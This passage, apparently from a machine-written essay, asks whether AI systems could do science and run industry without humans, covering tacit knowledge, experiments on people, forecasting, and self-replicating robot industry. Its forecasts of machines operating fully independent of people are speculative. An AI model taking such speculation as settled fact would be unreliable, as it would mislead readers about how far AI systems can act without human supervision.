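where r is the radius of the curve and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5°, the radius is 29 metres. At half that speed, it is 7 metres. Few cyclists know this rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

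The sociologist Harry Collins found the same problem in laboratories. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new carbon dioxide laser, the TEA laser, and several British groups tried to build their own. Collins reported in 1974 that no group had succeeded from written descriptions alone. Every group that built a working laser had been in personal contact with people who already had one. The length of the wires leading to the electrodes mattered, for example, and some builders got it right by copying the layout of a working laser before they knew it was important.

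Copying helped so much because it spared builders a long search. Suppose that ten details matter, that each has two options, and that the laser works only if all ten are right. There are 1,024 combinations, so a builder who learns only whether each attempt worked will need about 512 attempts on average. If each attempt also revealed how many details were right, the builder could change one at a time and finish in about ten attempts. A builder who visited a working laser could learn all ten details at once.

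But the Canadians who built the first laser had nobody to visit, so people can work out a tacit skill by trial if they have enough time and useful feedback. Machines have begun to do this. The robot that Bai and colleagues trained to load a chromatography instrument learned to fit a plate into a tight holder. It used a camera to line up the plate, lowered it until a force sensor detected contact, then shifted it sideways and continued once the load dropped. A technician might call this a feel for the fit. The system then saved the method as a script. Collins's laser builders could not save their skills this way, so robots have an advantage in passing on what they learn, at least between similar machines.

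The strength of this reply depends on the feedback the systems receive. At Genentech, Claude did not recognise foam as the problem until people explained it. Most of the improvement in the phone-packing robots also came from human teaching. King still rates people above machines in tacit understanding of experiments. The evidence so far suggests that AI systems can relearn one narrow skill at a time, often with people nearby to help.

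In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins separated bodily skills from knowledge that belongs to a community. He thought a machine could in principle balance a bicycle. But riding in traffic depends on local customs about who gives way, and he argued that these can be learned only by taking part in a society. Scientists likewise learn from their colleagues how much evidence a claim needs. A-Lab's builders and critics disagreed about how much was needed. An AI system would have to learn such standards to persuade human chemists. If AI systems only had to persuade each other, they could develop their own standards and test them by checking whether results that met them held up later.

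### People as subjects and events that happen once

Many important questions are about people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argue that new knowledge about medicine or economic policy will probably require experiments on people and organisations. They predict that societies will not let such experiments multiply quickly, and argue that societies should not. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra similarly says that the public may not want to be guinea pigs while a system is still making mistakes.

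People are also harder to study than materials. King thinks science suits AI partly because the physical world doesn't try to deceive anyone. But patients in a drug trial may claim to have taken pills they threw away, and companies in a study of tax policy may change their accounts once they learn of the study.

These limits are real, but they don't show that AI systems would need human scientists. A trial run entirely by machines would still need volunteers and legal permission. This differs from needing scientists, because volunteers do no research and little of the work. It also means the public could refuse to take part or to allow the trial.

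AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, argues that AI systems might need fewer experiments than some expect. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* notes that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, while self-driving cars took decades. Future AI systems might learn as efficiently as those teenagers, or more so. They could also study people through ChatGPT, which has a few hundred million conversations a day.

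The comparison somewhat overstates how quickly the teenager learns, because he or she has already spent at least 15 years learning how objects and people move. The conversations have the same weakness as the early hormone studies, because users choose what to ask and whether to follow the advice. A company could solve this by giving different answers to randomly chosen users, but it would then be experimenting on people, which would again raise the question of consent. Greater efficiency would still reduce the number of people each study needs.

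AI systems could gather new data even about events that happened only once. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed off the dinosaurs. They had found that a thin layer of clay in Italy contained about 30 times the usual amount of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. Geologists couldn't repeat the impact, but they could test the idea again at each new site by looking for iridium in rocks of the same age. A robot with a drill could collect such samples.

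An AI system that lost a table of boiling points could measure them all again, but some human records are irreplaceable. In 1054 Chinese astronomers saw a new star that stayed visible in daylight for 23 days. It was the explosion that produced the Crab Nebula. An AI system with its own telescope could measure how fast the nebula is expanding and estimate when the explosion happened, but it could not observe the explosion as those astronomers did.

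Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that some events, such as elections, are so unpredictable that trained people already forecast them about as well as possible. A 2026 reply, *ai is not normal technology*, cites findings by the Forecasting Research Institute that language models have overtaken the median member of the public and could match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right and machines can't forecast such events much better than human experts, that is no reason to think machines would need the experts' help.

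### Could robots build the robots and the laboratories?

Full independence requires machines that can also run the industries that supply a laboratory. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has published the most explicit forecast of how this might happen. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
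2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. With current physical technology, Davidson and Hadshar estimate, the robot-run industry could double in size about once a year.
3. Very small machines build things from individual atoms or molecules, and might copy themselves in days or weeks.

If the number of robots doubles every T years, then after t years it has grown by a factor of

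2^(t/T)

If the number of robots doubled every year, a thousand robots would become about a million in ten years. If it doubled every week, that would take ten weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources would set.

Nothing in economic history has grown like that on a large scale. According to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, the trend growth of output per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, a rate that doubles output in 23 years. This record doesn't rule out faster growth, since even 3% would have looked impossible a thousand years ago, but it is a reason to ask for strong evidence for predictions of it.

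The forecast also depends on robots making all of their own parts. If each robot needs u units of something that only people can make, and people make H units a year, then

robots built per year ≤ H/u

If the human workforce stayed the same size and equally productive, the number of robots would rise by a steady amount each year instead of doubling. RepRap, a project that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, is a small example of this reliance on people. Its 3D printers can print many of their own plastic parts, but users have to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the machine. Making motors and chips is much harder than printing plastic, and no group of machines has yet built a complete robot from raw materials without human labour.

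Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection concerns speed. They divide the spread of a technology into invention, product development, adoption by users, and changes to organisations and laws, and they argue that each stage has to wait for lessons from the others. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar feedback loop, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how many more cars each new version could drive. Electric motors also took decades to pay off, because factory owners first had to rearrange their machines. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they mention air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology. They argue that an AI system can't remove such obstacles by improving its own design, because the obstacles lie outside it.

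AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, will determine the pace, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The study is weak evidence about factories, because a doctor needs only a phone to consult ChatGPT, while a robot factory needs land, machinery and a power supply. AI Futures Project concedes that robots and factories face more barriers, though it doesn't consider them insurmountable. The argument about aggressive users may also apply to governments, since if one country allowed robot factories to spread, caution elsewhere would not stop them. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states would have an advantage.

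The 2026 reply makes the simpler point that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than AI, and is little help in predicting the world in 50 years. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept part of this, since they expect large changes over decades and write that they do not know what comes after. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that robots will take over industry soon, but it does not show that robots never could.

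Their case is also partly a recommendation that people keep supervising AI systems because it is safer. A society could require this even if the systems no longer needed human help. Without such a rule, AI systems would probably need human labour for longer than they needed human research. In the first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI systems do the planning and people do the physical work. The operators at Emerald Cloud Lab already have jobs of this kind.
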